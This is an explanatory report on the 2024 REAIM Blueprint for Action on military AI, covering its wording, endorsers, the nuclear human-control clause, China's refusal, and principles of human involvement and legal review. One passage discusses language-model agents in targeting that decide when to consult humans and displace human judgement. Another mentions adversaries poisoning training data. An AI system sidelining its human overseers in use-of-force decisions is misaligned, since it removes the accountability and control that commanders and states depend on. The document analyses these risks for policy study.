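# The 2024 REAIM Blueprint for Action on military AI: what it says

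## What is the Blueprint for Action, and what does endorsing it mean?

The Blueprint for Action is a short political document on how states should develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) in their armed forces. It came out of the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024, and 61 states supported it at the close of the summit. It is not a treaty, and a state that endorses it takes on no legal duty. Its 20 numbered paragraphs cover the benefits and risks of military AI, the principles that should govern its use, and how governments should continue discussing it.

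### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea began the REAIM series in 2023. Until then, diplomats had dealt with military AI mainly in a Geneva expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems, which select and attack targets without further human action. The REAIM organisers set a wider agenda, including software that advises commanders and AI connected with nuclear weapons, and opened the meetings to companies, academics and civil society groups as well as governments. According to the Dutch government, about 2,000 delegates attended the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023. The summit ended with a joint Call to Action, and the Dutch hosts announced the Global Commission, an expert body to advise on military AI. A third summit followed in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Kenya will host a fourth in Nairobi in April 2027, according to *Framing Expectations for the Fourth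 REAIM Summit* (Harjani, 2026).

South Korea hosted the Seoul summit with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom. The Korea Herald reported that 1,952 people from 96 countries attended, including 38 officials of ministerial rank (*Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use*, 2024, on the news portal Daum). The programme had three plenary discussions and 47 breakout sessions, and ministers and other government representatives held a separate roundtable on the second day.

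In the first half of 2024, the summit's organisers held regional consultations in Singapore, Istanbul, Nairobi, Santiago and online. South Korea then distilled the views it had heard into the Blueprint, according to *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026), written for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. A group of 35 countries, including China, negotiated and agreed the wording before the summit, Tobias Vestner and Simon Cleobury reported in *Putting the Second REAIM Summit into Context*, an article in the online law and security policy journal Just Security. Ministers therefore had a finished text when they met in Seoul, and each government had only to decide whether to endorse it.

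### A preamble, 20 paragraphs and three parts

The South Korean government released the text on 10 September, the summit's last day, and The Readable's *Full statement* (2024) reproduces it in full. The preamble of REAIM (2024) says AI has "extraordinary potential to transform every aspect of military affairs" and lists humanitarian, legal, security, technological, societal and ethical risks. The general rule is that armed forces should apply AI responsibly throughout a system's life cycle and in compliance with international law, "in particular, international humanitarian law".

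International humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict. It applies to every side, whoever started the war. Among other things, it requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and forbids attacks likely to cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. Much of it is set out in the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their additional protocols, treaties that bind the states that have joined them.

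The numbered paragraphs come under three headings, which match the themes of the summit's three plenary sessions. Paragraphs 1 to 6 cover the impact of AI on international peace and security. Paragraphs 7 to 12 cover putting responsible AI into practice, and paragraph 9 lists six principles. The remaining eight cover future governance. The Blueprint closes by inviting states to "join" it, and companies, universities, civil society groups and international organisations to "support and associate with" it.

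### What the verbs commit a state to

The Blueprint's verbs largely determine how much it asks of a government. Its 20 paragraphs form one long sentence that begins with "we invite all stakeholders" and the word "to", and each paragraph supplies a verb to complete it.

| Opening verb | Paragraphs | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Recognize | 2, 3, 4, 13, 18 | 5 |
| Stress | 5, 8, 12, 15 | 4 |
| Commit | 10, 16, 20 | 3 |
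| Acknowledge | 9, 19 | 2 |
| Affirm | 1, 7 | 2 |
| Underscore | 6 | 1 |
| Encourage | 11 | 1 |
| Emphasize | 14 | 1 |
| Note | 17 | 1 |

Eleven of the 20 paragraphs open with "recognize", "stress" or "acknowledge". A government that recognizes a risk agrees that the risk exists but does not promise to do anything about it. In paragraph 11, endorsers go slightly further and encourage the "development" of legal review procedures and confidence-building measures, but they do not commit to carrying out a review or adopting a measure.

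Only three paragraphs open with "Commit", and each concerns talk or cooperation. Paragraph 10 commits endorsing states to further discussions and to "promoting dialogue on developing measures". The measures listed are substantial, including testing and evaluation protocols, national oversight mechanisms, continuous monitoring, training programmes and clear accountability frameworks, but states commit only to discussing how to develop them. Paragraph 16 commits states to strengthening international cooperation on capacity-building, which means helping states with less expertise to acquire it. Paragraph 20 commits them to continuing global and regional dialogue. A government could honour all three commitments by attending meetings and taking part in training programmes.

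The Blueprint uses the word "must" in two places. Under paragraph 7, states must develop, deploy and use AI applications in accordance with international law, and under paragraph 9(b) they must apply AI capabilities in accordance with national and international law. The other principles use softer wording, such as that AI applications "should be" ethical and that human involvement "needs to be" maintained. States have to obey the law that binds them whether or not they endorse a summit document, so "must" adds no new obligation in those two places. The Blueprint does not use the word where it goes beyond existing law.

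The 2023 Call to Action has 25 paragraphs, 24 of which open with "We". Its only subheading, "Our call to action", comes before paragraph 17 and does not mark off a subject, so the same topics recur in different places. The exchange of good practices or lessons learnt, for example, comes up in paragraphs 8, 14, 18, 23 and 24. The Blueprint sorts its material by subject and twice uses "must", a word that does not appear in the Call. However, its promises are less direct. The 2023 endorsers spoke for themselves, as in "we will work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable", while the 2024 endorsers invited all stakeholders, themselves included, to affirm, recognize and commit.

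### What "non-binding" means in practice

Lee's Reuters report from Seoul, *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*, called the Blueprint "legally non-binding". States bind themselves to a treaty by a formal act, usually ratification, and other states can then hold them to it in law. The Blueprint has no such procedure, nor does it have a reporting requirement, a deadline or a body to check what endorsers do. A government that endorsed it and then ignored it would face political embarrassment at most.

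Endorsement does not bind a later government either. The United States supported the Blueprint under President Biden but declined to endorse the 2026 document that followed it under President Trump. By contrast, the law that paragraph 7 refers to binds states whether or not they endorsed the Blueprint.

Endorsement does provide a public signal. Harjani and Liu (2026), in *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit*, treat the number of endorsers of a REAIM text as an indicator of how far states are willing to limit military AI. In *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025), a commentary for RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, Manoj Harjani argued that a binding agreement may be a long way off or may never come, and that in the meantime much depends on whether summits like REAIM can entrench norms that deter bad behaviour.

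He complained that the Blueprint came with no guidance on implementation, no institution and no money. He suggested working groups on particular issues, each under one of the five co-hosts, and a larger mandate for the Global Commission, paid for by the endorsing states. As his proposal suggests, a state that endorsed the text in 2024 did not have to lead anything, fund anything or report to anyone.

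### Who endorsed it

Sixty-one states had endorsed the Blueprint by the close of the summit, according to the official account, *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. They included the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Japan, Pakistan, Ukraine, South Korea, Sweden and Switzerland. Some regions had few endorsers. Among the members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, only Singapore, Brunei and the Philippines had endorsed the text by January 2025, RSIS noted, although Singapore had co-hosted the summit and one of the regional consultations.

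China took part in the ministerial roundtable but did not endorse the Blueprint, although it had endorsed the Call to Action the year before. It objected mainly to the wording on nuclear weapons, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. Russia had no chance to endorse either document, because the organisers did not invite it to The Hague or Seoul after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Israel has endorsed neither document. India attended both summits but endorsed neither document, according to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* for 2023 and the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* for 2024.

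Published figures for the two documents vary, mostly because writers round them. Counts of the Call to Action's endorsers range from "more than 50", in Harjani and Liu, to "around 60", in Lee's Reuters report. The rounded figures all fit the most exact count, 57, which Just Security gave a month after the summit in The Hague. The same article put 80 states at the 2023 government roundtable, which means about 71 per cent of the governments present endorsed the Call. In Seoul, 61 of 96 countries endorsed the Blueprint, or about 64 per cent. The two attendance figures are not quite comparable, because the South Korean ministry counted only "over 90" governments at its own roundtable, but the share fell even on that smaller base. The Blueprint had four more endorsers than the Call, while the number of governments that attended without endorsing grew by more than four.

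The invitation to join had no closing date, but the published totals show no sign of growth, with "more than 60" in January 2025 and "around 60" in July 2026, when Harjani reviewed the series. REAIM documents can gain endorsers after their summits. The 2026 document had 40 three weeks after its summit and later reached 45, according to the official list in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026).

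### Lowest common denominator or foundation?

Brianna Rosen, a senior fellow at Just Security who chaired and spoke at sessions in Seoul, discussed the Blueprint within days of the summit on a Just Security podcast, *Strategic Risks of AI and Recapping the 2024 REAIM Summit* (2024). She called its principles, which include human control, accountability and respect for international law, "quite banal" and "the lowest common denominator of agreement amongst experts". Yet about a third of the governments present did not endorse the Blueprint. She concluded that states still disagree about the idea of "responsible AI", with democracies taking a more values-driven approach than authoritarian governments.

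The Blueprint's verbs support Rosen's description of the text, but her inference about the countries that did not endorse it is weaker. Some governments object to the forum rather than the principles. Brazil, India and South Africa supported the 2023 summit but did not endorse its document because they were wary of building norms outside the United Nations, Vestner and Cleobury explained in Just Security. China had helped to negotiate the Blueprint and objected mainly to one passage. Support for the Blueprint also did not divide neatly by type of government, since India and Israel stayed out and Brunei, an absolute monarchy, joined. Rosen warned against reading the lack of consensus as a lack of concern. She reported that in one session Chinese representatives had privately expressed worry about Israel's use of AI in Gaza.

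The hosts did not claim that the text was complete. Cho Tae-yul, then South Korea's foreign minister, told delegates that "The Blueprint is our foundation, and we must now build upon it" (Cho, 2024, *Closing Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul*). He said the next task was to turn principles into concrete actions. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, went further and told Reuters that the document laid out what kind of risk assessments states should make and how they could take confidence-building measures. That description is generous, because the preamble mentions the need to assess risks only in general terms, and paragraph 11 encourages the development of confidence-building measures without giving a method.

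Giacomo Persi Paoli of UNIDIR offered a better defence of the modest wording. He called the Blueprint "an incremental step forward" and warned that moving too fast would drive many countries away. He has a point, since China did not endorse even a text with almost no obligations. But China's absence can also support Rosen's impatience, because the weak wording did not win the wide agreement that might have justified it. She argued that governments could act without waiting for that agreement. They could publish redacted versions of their rules for military AI and compile examples of responsible use on their own, and work out with other states how international law applies to particular systems. The Blueprint allows all of these steps but does not require them.

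## What does it say about international peace and security?

The first six paragraphs of the Blueprint cover how military AI could make war less harmful, more likely or harder to contain. The wording is general except for a clause on nuclear weapons in paragraph 5, which became the most disputed passage in the document.

### Benefits and risks

Paragraph 1 sets the general aim that states should develop, deploy and use military AI in a way that "maintains and does not undermine" international peace, security and stability. The 2023 Call to Action asked only that military AI not undermine security and stability. The word "maintains" demands more because it suggests that AI should help keep the peace, but the paragraph gives no test for whether a system does so.

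Paragraph 2 says AI may help armed forces follow international humanitarian law and protect civilians by improving their situational awareness, precision, accuracy and efficiency. For instance, a commander who knows more about who is inside a building could call off a strike. The paragraph also says AI may support peacekeeping and help inspectors check that states are keeping to arms control agreements. The Call mentioned reducing harm to civilians, but not peacekeeping or arms control.

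Precision can also create danger, though the Blueprint counts it only as a benefit. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025) warn in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a paper for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, that AI could improve the guidance of conventional long-range missiles and help track mobile nuclear launchers. A state that expects to lose its launchers to these missiles has a reason to launch its nuclear weapons early in a crisis.

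Paragraph 3 covers risks, "both foreseeable and unforeseeable". Design flaws, biased data or algorithms, and misuse could arise with any AI system. Others come from the way AI interacts with conflicts between states, and could arise even if a system worked as its designers intended. These are an arms race, miscalculation, escalation and a lower threshold for conflict, meaning that governments would resort to force more readily. The paragraph does not explain how AI would cause any of these four, or which is most likely.

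The Call was less specific than the Blueprint about the risks but more open about the limits of what governments knew. It mentioned "unintended escalation", and its endorsers admitted that they "do not and cannot fully comprehend and anticipate" the implications of military AI. They also warned that a state that adopts AI too slowly may suffer a military disadvantage, while one that adopts it without enough testing may cause inadvertent harm. Together, those two fears drive an arms race, although the Call did not use the term. The Blueprint mentions an arms race but omits the warning about adopting AI too slowly.

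### Five applications that deserve attention

Paragraph 4 names five "possible high impact applications":

- AI-enabled weapons;
- decision-support systems for combat operations, which analyse information and recommend actions to a commander;
- AI in cyber operations;
- AI in electronic warfare, such as jamming an enemy's radar or radio;
- AI in information operations, which try to influence what an enemy or a population believes.

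The Call named no class of application. The 2024 list also covers much more than the autonomous weapons on the Geneva expert group's agenda, since a system that recommends targets to a commander need not be a weapon.

However, the paragraph asks only for "particular policy attention" to these applications. The US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a separate non-binding text from November 2023, is more specific than the Blueprint about how to handle such applications, though less specific about which ones count. Its endorsers agree that senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of AI with "high-consequence applications", according to the text that Steene and Jenks (2023) reproduce with a commentary in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*.

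Paragraph 4 lists cyber operations as a use of AI but does not mention attacks on AI systems. Su and colleagues nonetheless credit it with an unusually explicit mention of adversarial attacks, in which an enemy corrupts or deceives an AI system.

### Weapons of mass destruction and "irresponsible actors"

Paragraph 5 begins with the need to stop AI from contributing to the spread of weapons of mass destruction to states or non-state actors, such as terrorist groups. The Call did not mention these weapons. The paragraph adds that AI technologies "support and do not hinder" disarmament, arms control and non-proliferation. This is presumably an aim, although it is worded as a fact.

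Existing law addresses part of this problem. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, from 2004, obliges states to refrain from helping non-state actors acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and to outlaw such activity at home. Export controls cover some of the hardware and software behind AI, but Su and colleagues point out that AI is hard to control this way because it can be intangible and has both civilian and military uses. The Blueprint does not suggest how to overcome this difficulty.

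Paragraph 6 calls for "robust control and security measures" to keep harmful military AI from "irresponsible actors", but says these measures should not undermine equitable access to the benefits of civilian AI. The Blueprint does not define an irresponsible actor. A terrorist group would surely qualify, but governments disagree about which other governments do. The paragraph also does not explain how to treat chips that have both civilian and military uses. The United States restricts China's access to advanced semiconductors, and the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada linked this dispute to China's caution in Seoul. Both governments could cite paragraph 6 to support their positions, the United States for its call for security measures and China for its language on equitable access.

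### The nuclear clause, phrase by phrase

In the last part of paragraph 5, endorsers stress that it is "especially crucial" to keep people in charge of certain steps in decisions about using nuclear weapons. The scope of the clause depends on a few short phrases.

The Blueprint calls for "human control and involvement" but does not define either word. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a factsheet from a US advocacy and research group, distinguishes two common meanings of human control. A human "in the loop" must authorise a weapon to engage a target, while a human "on the loop" can stop an automated action but does not have to approve it. The Blueprint does not choose between them. A year after the Seoul summit, SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) still found limited clarity about what states meant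 by such terms. Even a clear rule would leave practical problems. An officer with two minutes to confirm a machine's warning is involved but may not have much control, and operators can trust a system's output too much or too little.

In the phrase "all actions critical to informing and executing", "all" is broad, but "critical" narrows it because each government can judge for itself which actions are critical. "Informing" covers work done before a leader decides, such as detecting a possible attack, judging whether it is real and preparing options. "Executing" covers later steps, such as transmitting a launch order. The wording presupposes that a human makes the decision in between.

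The clause describes decisions to use nuclear weapons as "sovereign decisions", meaning that they belong to the state that owns the weapons, and it gives no outside body a role in them. Nuclear-armed states differ in who may authorise use and in how much they disclose about the chain of command, which makes a common standard of human control harder to write. The clause applies to decisions on "employment", or use, so it does not cover AI that helps to design or maintain the weapons.

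Early warning shows how much these phrases leave open. Suppose a satellite detects the heat of a rocket, software classifies it as a missile attack, and officers pass the warning to the head of government. The clause does not forbid the software. One government could decide that having a single officer confirm the classification is enough human control, while another could require analysts to check the raw data independently. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* notes that leaders may have only minutes in a launch-on-warning scenario, where a state fires before the incoming missiles land.

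The software in that example carries several risks. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, by Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani, points out that developers have little real data to train such systems on, so one that does well in simulations may fail in a real crisis. An enemy could tamper with the training data so that the system ignores a particular threat. People under pressure may also defer to a machine's recommendation because it looks more objective than a colleague's.

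The clause ends with "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons", so a state can endorse rules on how others use nuclear weapons without accepting that anyone should keep them.

### Where the wording came from

Most of the clause predates the REAIM summits and comes from *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, a 2022 working paper by France, the United Kingdom and the United States for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The paper does not mention AI, but in it the three governments promised, in the same words, to maintain human control and involvement for the same actions, and called this "long-standing policy".

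The United States then put the sentence into the first draft of its own declaration on military AI, released at the Hague summit in February 2023, as the Washington Examiner reported at the time in *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*. Although this clause was available to the governments that endorsed the Call to Action that week, the Call does not contain a nuclear clause. The sentence was no longer in the US declaration by November 2023, when other states joined. Many of them did not want to legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing to constrain them, according to Depp (2024) in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*. The Blueprint's closing words about a world free of nuclear weapons seem to address that worry, since the 2022 sentence did not include them.

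Su and colleagues say the Blueprint "replicates" the 2022 text. It repeats the core phrase but changes the verb before it. In 2022 three governments wrote "we will maintain", and the American draft of 2023 used "States should maintain". In 2024 the 61 states that endorsed the Blueprint stressed that maintaining control was crucial, but did not promise to maintain it.

Of the 61 endorsing states, only France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States have nuclear weapons, and all but Pakistan had written the clause on human control of those weapons. Depp noted in March 2024 that Pakistan had made no statement on the subject. Pakistan was therefore the only nuclear-armed state to take a new position by endorsing the clause.

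### How the press reported it

Many readers saw a shortened version of the clause. AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024) quoted a commitment to human control "for all actions... concerning nuclear weapons employment", leaving out the words "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". Without those words, the clause appears to cover every action connected with the use of nuclear weapons, including routine steps that no government would call critical.

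Other outlets went further. Fortune (2024), which carried the AFP report, presented the agreement as a ban. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) used the same shortened quotation and described a promise to keep nuclear weapons "solely in human control". Forces News wrote of "ruling out AI's involvement". The clause does not rule out AI involvement, because a person can control an action while software does part of the work.

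AFP's opening sentence made the opposite mistake by saying humans should make "the key decisions" on using nuclear weapons, which leaves out the information that leads to a decision and the steps that carry it out. A Reuters report in ThePrint came closer, referring to the importance of "human control and involvement in nuclear weapons employment".

### China's refusal and the Lima statement

Vestner and Cleobury, writing in Just Security, name this clause as China's main objection but do not explain what in the wording troubled Beijing. China's public account of the summit does not explain it either. In *Chinese delegation elaborates on China’s principles of AI governance at summit* (2024), the Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported that the head of the delegation, Ma Shengkun, called for prudence, risk assessment and training. A foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, listed principles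 such as a "people-centered approach" and multilateralism. The report does not quote either of them on nuclear weapons.

Two months later, China accepted a related statement. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records that the two leaders, meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's official summary made the same point, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. Biden's national security adviser said it was the first time the two countries had made this statement, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024).

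China may have refused the Blueprint because it also covers informing and executing decisions to use nuclear weapons, while the Lima statement covers only the decision itself. A wish to let machines make that decision was probably not the reason. *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says China is improving its early warning and its command and control, and argues that nuclear transparency should be voluntary and suit each country's circumstances. A government with those views could well dislike a clause that covers its warning systems. But China has not made that argument in public, and the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada offered other explanations, including military competition with the United States and a preference for rules made at the United Nations.

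### The UN vote and the 2026 summit

The UN explanation was tested in 2025, when Mexico took the subject to the General Assembly. *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), adopted as resolution 80/23, "demands" human control and oversight of the systems that states use to command and communicate with their nuclear forces. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that these systems will not independently initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons. It cites the Lima statement and the French and British wording of 2022, but not the Blueprint.

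The resolution is not binding. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour, although the Arms Control Association lists statements from seven of them supporting human control.

| State | Blueprint, 2024 | Resolution 80/23, 2025 | Statements on human control |
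|---|---|---|---|
| China | Did not endorse | Abstained | Lima statement, 2024; white paper, 2025 |
| France | Endorsed | Against | Joint working paper, 2022 |
| India | Did not endorse | Abstained | Speech in Geneva, 2026 |
| Israel | Did not endorse | Against | None listed |
| North Korea | Did not endorse | Against | None listed |
| Pakistan | Endorsed | Abstained | Submission to the UN |
| Russia | No invitation | Against | Report to the NPT conference, 2026 |
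| United Kingdom | Endorsed | Against | AI strategy and joint working paper, 2022 |
| United States | Endorsed | Against | Joint working paper, 2022; report to the NPT conference, 2026 |

France, the United Kingdom and the United States objected that the resolution did not reflect AI's potential benefits for nuclear command systems, RSIS reported. Their objection confirms that the 2022 sentence was never meant to keep AI out of those systems. Russia thought the nuclear-armed states should discuss the matter among themselves first. Pakistan complained that the text ignored risks outside command systems and differences in how states manage their arsenals. China reasoned similarly to the other nuclear powers, so moving the question to the United Nations did not win its support.

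These votes are consistent with the Blueprint, because a government can accept human control over the actions it considers critical and still reject a demand that covers whole systems and comes with a request to publish its policies. But the votes show how little the four nuclear-armed endorsers were willing to add to the clause.

The Pathways to Action, the outcome document of the 2026 summit in A Coruña, has no nuclear clause. Harjani and Liu found the omission unsurprising, because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they use their arsenals. That explains why the summit did not take up the Global Commission's proposal for a legally binding agreement on the subject, but not fully why the document omits the milder sentence from 2024, which three nuclear-armed states had written.

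China did not endorse the 2026 A Coruña document either, although that document left out the nuclear clause. Its delegate spoke there about "human-centered military artificial intelligence", according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. The nuclear wording may have contributed to China's decision in 2024, but by 2026 China had other reasons to stay out.

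The United States also declined to endorse the 2026 text, but it kept the policy behind the clause. In May 2026 the Trump administration told the NPT review conference that it would in all cases keep a human "in the loop" for "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons.

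## What does it say about human responsibility, human control and legal review?

The only weapons with a separate clause on human control in the Blueprint are nuclear weapons. For other military AI, the Blueprint covers people and law in paragraphs 7 to 12, under the heading "Implementing responsible AI in the military domain".

### International law and national policy

Paragraph 7 names the UN Charter and human rights law as well as humanitarian law. The Charter governs when a state may use force, and human rights law limits what a state may do to people in both peace and war, including in matters such as privacy and discrimination. The 2023 REAIM text referred only to international law in general, so the mentions of humanitarian law and human rights law are new. They create no obligations, but they make it harder for an endorser to argue that either body of law is irrelevant to military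 AI. The words "as applicable" still leave room for dispute, because governments and lawyers disagree about how far human rights law applies in war.

Human rights law matters long before an attack, because software that identifies people may learn from face images, movement records and phone data that a state gathered through mass surveillance. The UN held its first informal exchange on military AI in Geneva in June 2026. Three lawyers and campaigners, Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta, reported in *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism* that most delegations affirmed that human rights law applies. But delegates mentioned privacy only in passing and largely treated data as a neutral technical input. So many governments accept wording like paragraph 7's without working out what it requires.

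In paragraph 8, endorsers stress the importance of national strategies, principles, standards, policies and, "as appropriate", legislation. The Call invited states to develop frameworks, strategies and principles but did not mention legislation. Neither document describes what a national policy should contain. *‘Responsible AI’ in the Military Domain*, a 2023 post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, warned that the vagueness of "responsible AI" lets each state decide what is responsible.

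Even a detailed policy may not reach the officials who buy the systems. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) tested the US Defense Department's rules for buying software against an imagined AI targeting programme. The department had extensive high-level guidance on responsible AI, but its purchasing rules required neither a planning document on human oversight nor a check on it before the project moved forward.

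### Responsibility, involvement and understanding

Three of the six principles in paragraph 9 are general. AI applications should be "ethical and human-centric" (a), armed forces must apply AI lawfully (b), and safeguards should reduce the risk of malfunction and bias (d). The Blueprint does not define "human-centric". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to protect people in war, gives the idea two parts in its April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*. They are concern for the people AI may affect and attention to the legal duties of the people who use it.

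The remaining principles concern responsibility (c), involvement (e) and understanding (f). An army can satisfy one and fail the others. A general who sends out an autonomous drone is responsible for the attack but not involved in selecting the target. An officer who approves each name on a list is involved, but may not know how the software compiled it. The engineer who built the software may understand it well but have no part in the decision to use it.

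Responsibility gets the firmest wording. In 2023, endorsers promised to "work to ensure" that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions when using AI. Paragraph 9(c) of the 2024 Blueprint states that humans "remain" responsible and accountable, and that responsibility and accountability "can never be transferred to machines". It also covers the effects of AI as well as decisions. However, it only states that humans are responsible, whereas the 2023 promise committed governments to work to ensure this. It also does not specify which human is responsible, which could be the commander, the programmer or the official who approved the purchase. The Pathways to Action, the 2026 REAIM text, narrows this a little by naming both states and individuals, covering omissions as well as actions, and encouraging clear chains of command.

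A rule that humans are responsible does not guarantee that a court can convict anyone. Marta Bo (2026) of the Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, studied this problem in Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that began by using AI to sift drone footage. War crimes generally require intent and knowledge, and she pointed out that these are difficult to prove. A commander who believed the software when it labelled a school as a barracks may have had neither.

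Under paragraph 9(e), "appropriate human involvement" must continue through development, deployment and use. The paragraph also calls for "appropriate measures that relate to human judgement and control over the use of force", which is weaker than calling for control itself.

Paragraph 9(f) says relevant personnel should be able to "adequately understand, explain, trace and trust" what an AI system produces. Tracing an output means following it back to the data and steps behind it, which even developers often cannot do for neural networks. The paragraph adds that efforts to improve explainability "need to continue", a partial acknowledgement of this difficulty.

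The word "trust" is odd here, because people may already defer to machines too readily, as with nuclear warning software. Psychologists call this automation bias. The Call addressed it more directly, asking for research, education and training on how users rely on AI. Its paragraph on human oversight also mentioned "human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". The Blueprint includes training programmes among the measures for discussion, but it doesn't warn about users' reliance on AI or about these human limitations.

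That omission matters because armed forces want AI partly for its speed. In October 2026 Robin Geiss, the director of UNIDIR, told journalists that AI was "on track to crowding out human decision-making" in war (Global Issues, *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare*, 2026). He said it was shortening the time between identifying a target and striking it. An officer with less time can be formally involved in more decisions without thinking carefully about each one.

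### Why states can agree on "appropriate"

Governments want people involved for different reasons. The philosopher Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, lists safety, the ability to hold someone responsible, human dignity and institutional stability. These reasons can lead to different rules. Thorough testing before deployment may be enough for safety, but dignity may require a person to consider each decision to kill. The word "appropriate" lets governments agree that people should be involved without choosing between such rules.

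The word also has a practical use. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, while staff planning an air strike may have days to study a building. A single requirement for both could leave the ship defenceless or be far too weak for the air strike.

The drawback is that a government can describe almost any existing practice as appropriate. Davidovic notes that most policymakers agree on some form of "context-appropriate" human judgement, the phrase used in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, even where it is unclear what they have agreed to. As a modest minimum, she proposes that human judgement should be a key part of the explanation and justification for an outcome. If someone asks why an army hit one building and not another, the answer should refer to what a person judged.

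She argues that agents built on large language models could fail even this test. Such an agent can interpret a commander's goal, break it into smaller tasks, direct sensors to collect more data and decide when to consult a human. It also remembers earlier events, which may lead it to treat two similar situations differently. If a target emerges from intelligence the agent has combined, the agent's interpretation is the main explanation for the choice, even if a human later approves the strike.

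One reply is that people still exercise judgement when they design and test the agent. Davidovic answers that their intentions may be too remote to explain a particular attack, since the agent keeps revising its plan. Another reply is that humans could supervise the agent as it works, but she thinks the volume and speed of its processing would force them to rely on another AI system.

Her argument is strongest where the human sees only the agent's summary. It is weaker where analysts check the original video and reports, because their judgement can still explain the decision. Her argument is also partly a forecast, since her main illustration is Lattice, a battle-management system from the US company Anduril, and she found no public evidence that a language-model agent runs it. The US Defense Department did promise in its January 2026 AI strategy to develop agents for work "from campaign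 planning to kill chain execution".

The Pathways to Action partly explains what "appropriate" means. It states that decision-support systems should "support, not replace" human judgement, and that the right degree of human involvement depends on the operational context, the system's function and technical characteristics, the risks and benefits, and human factors such as training and fatigue. The mention of fatigue restores part of the 2023 warning about human limits. Officials can check these factors, but the list still sets no minimum degree of involvement.

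### Testing people and machines together

In paragraph 10, states commit only to discuss measures, including testing and evaluation as well as verification, validation and accreditation. Verification checks that developers built a system to its specification, and validation checks that it does what its users need. Accreditation is official approval for a particular use.

A session at the Seoul summit showed why testing the software alone is not enough. In *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*, Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) observed that many military systems rely on a human to correct the machine's errors, but testers generally do not check whether people can do so. In their example, an algorithm that is right 95 per cent of the time but whose mistakes are hard for users to fix may be less reliable in practice than one that is right 90 per cent of the time and works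 better with its users. People can also overrule the machine when it is right.

Testing people and software together is difficult because AI systems usually need huge numbers of trials, but a test may have only tens of human participants. Simulated users could help, but Helmer and colleagues said there was not yet a validated way to simulate them. This also affects the principle of human involvement, because an army that has not run such tests does not know whether human involvement works as a safeguard.

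### Legal review

Paragraph 11 encourages "effective legal review procedures", a subject the Call did not mention. The idea comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under that article, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) describes this as a gatekeeping duty, and it applies in peacetime as well as war.

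The reviewer considers how armed forces would normally use the weapon, rather than every possible misuse, and checks that use against all the international law that binds the state. Buchan imagines an armed autonomous vehicle that can tell soldiers from civilians at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but is much less accurate otherwise. A reviewer could approve it with conditions for commanders to follow. If no conditions would make its use lawful, the state could not field it.

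More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, but Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct reviews. The true number may be higher, because states often keep reviews secret. Reviews are also hard to conduct. SIPRI (2017) pointed out that Article 36 sets out no method for them, and reviewers need expertise in several branches of law and enough technical knowledge to interpret test results. RSIS noted that only a few countries have this capacity. A state that buys a weapon abroad cannot rely on assurances from the seller or the seller's government in place of its own review.

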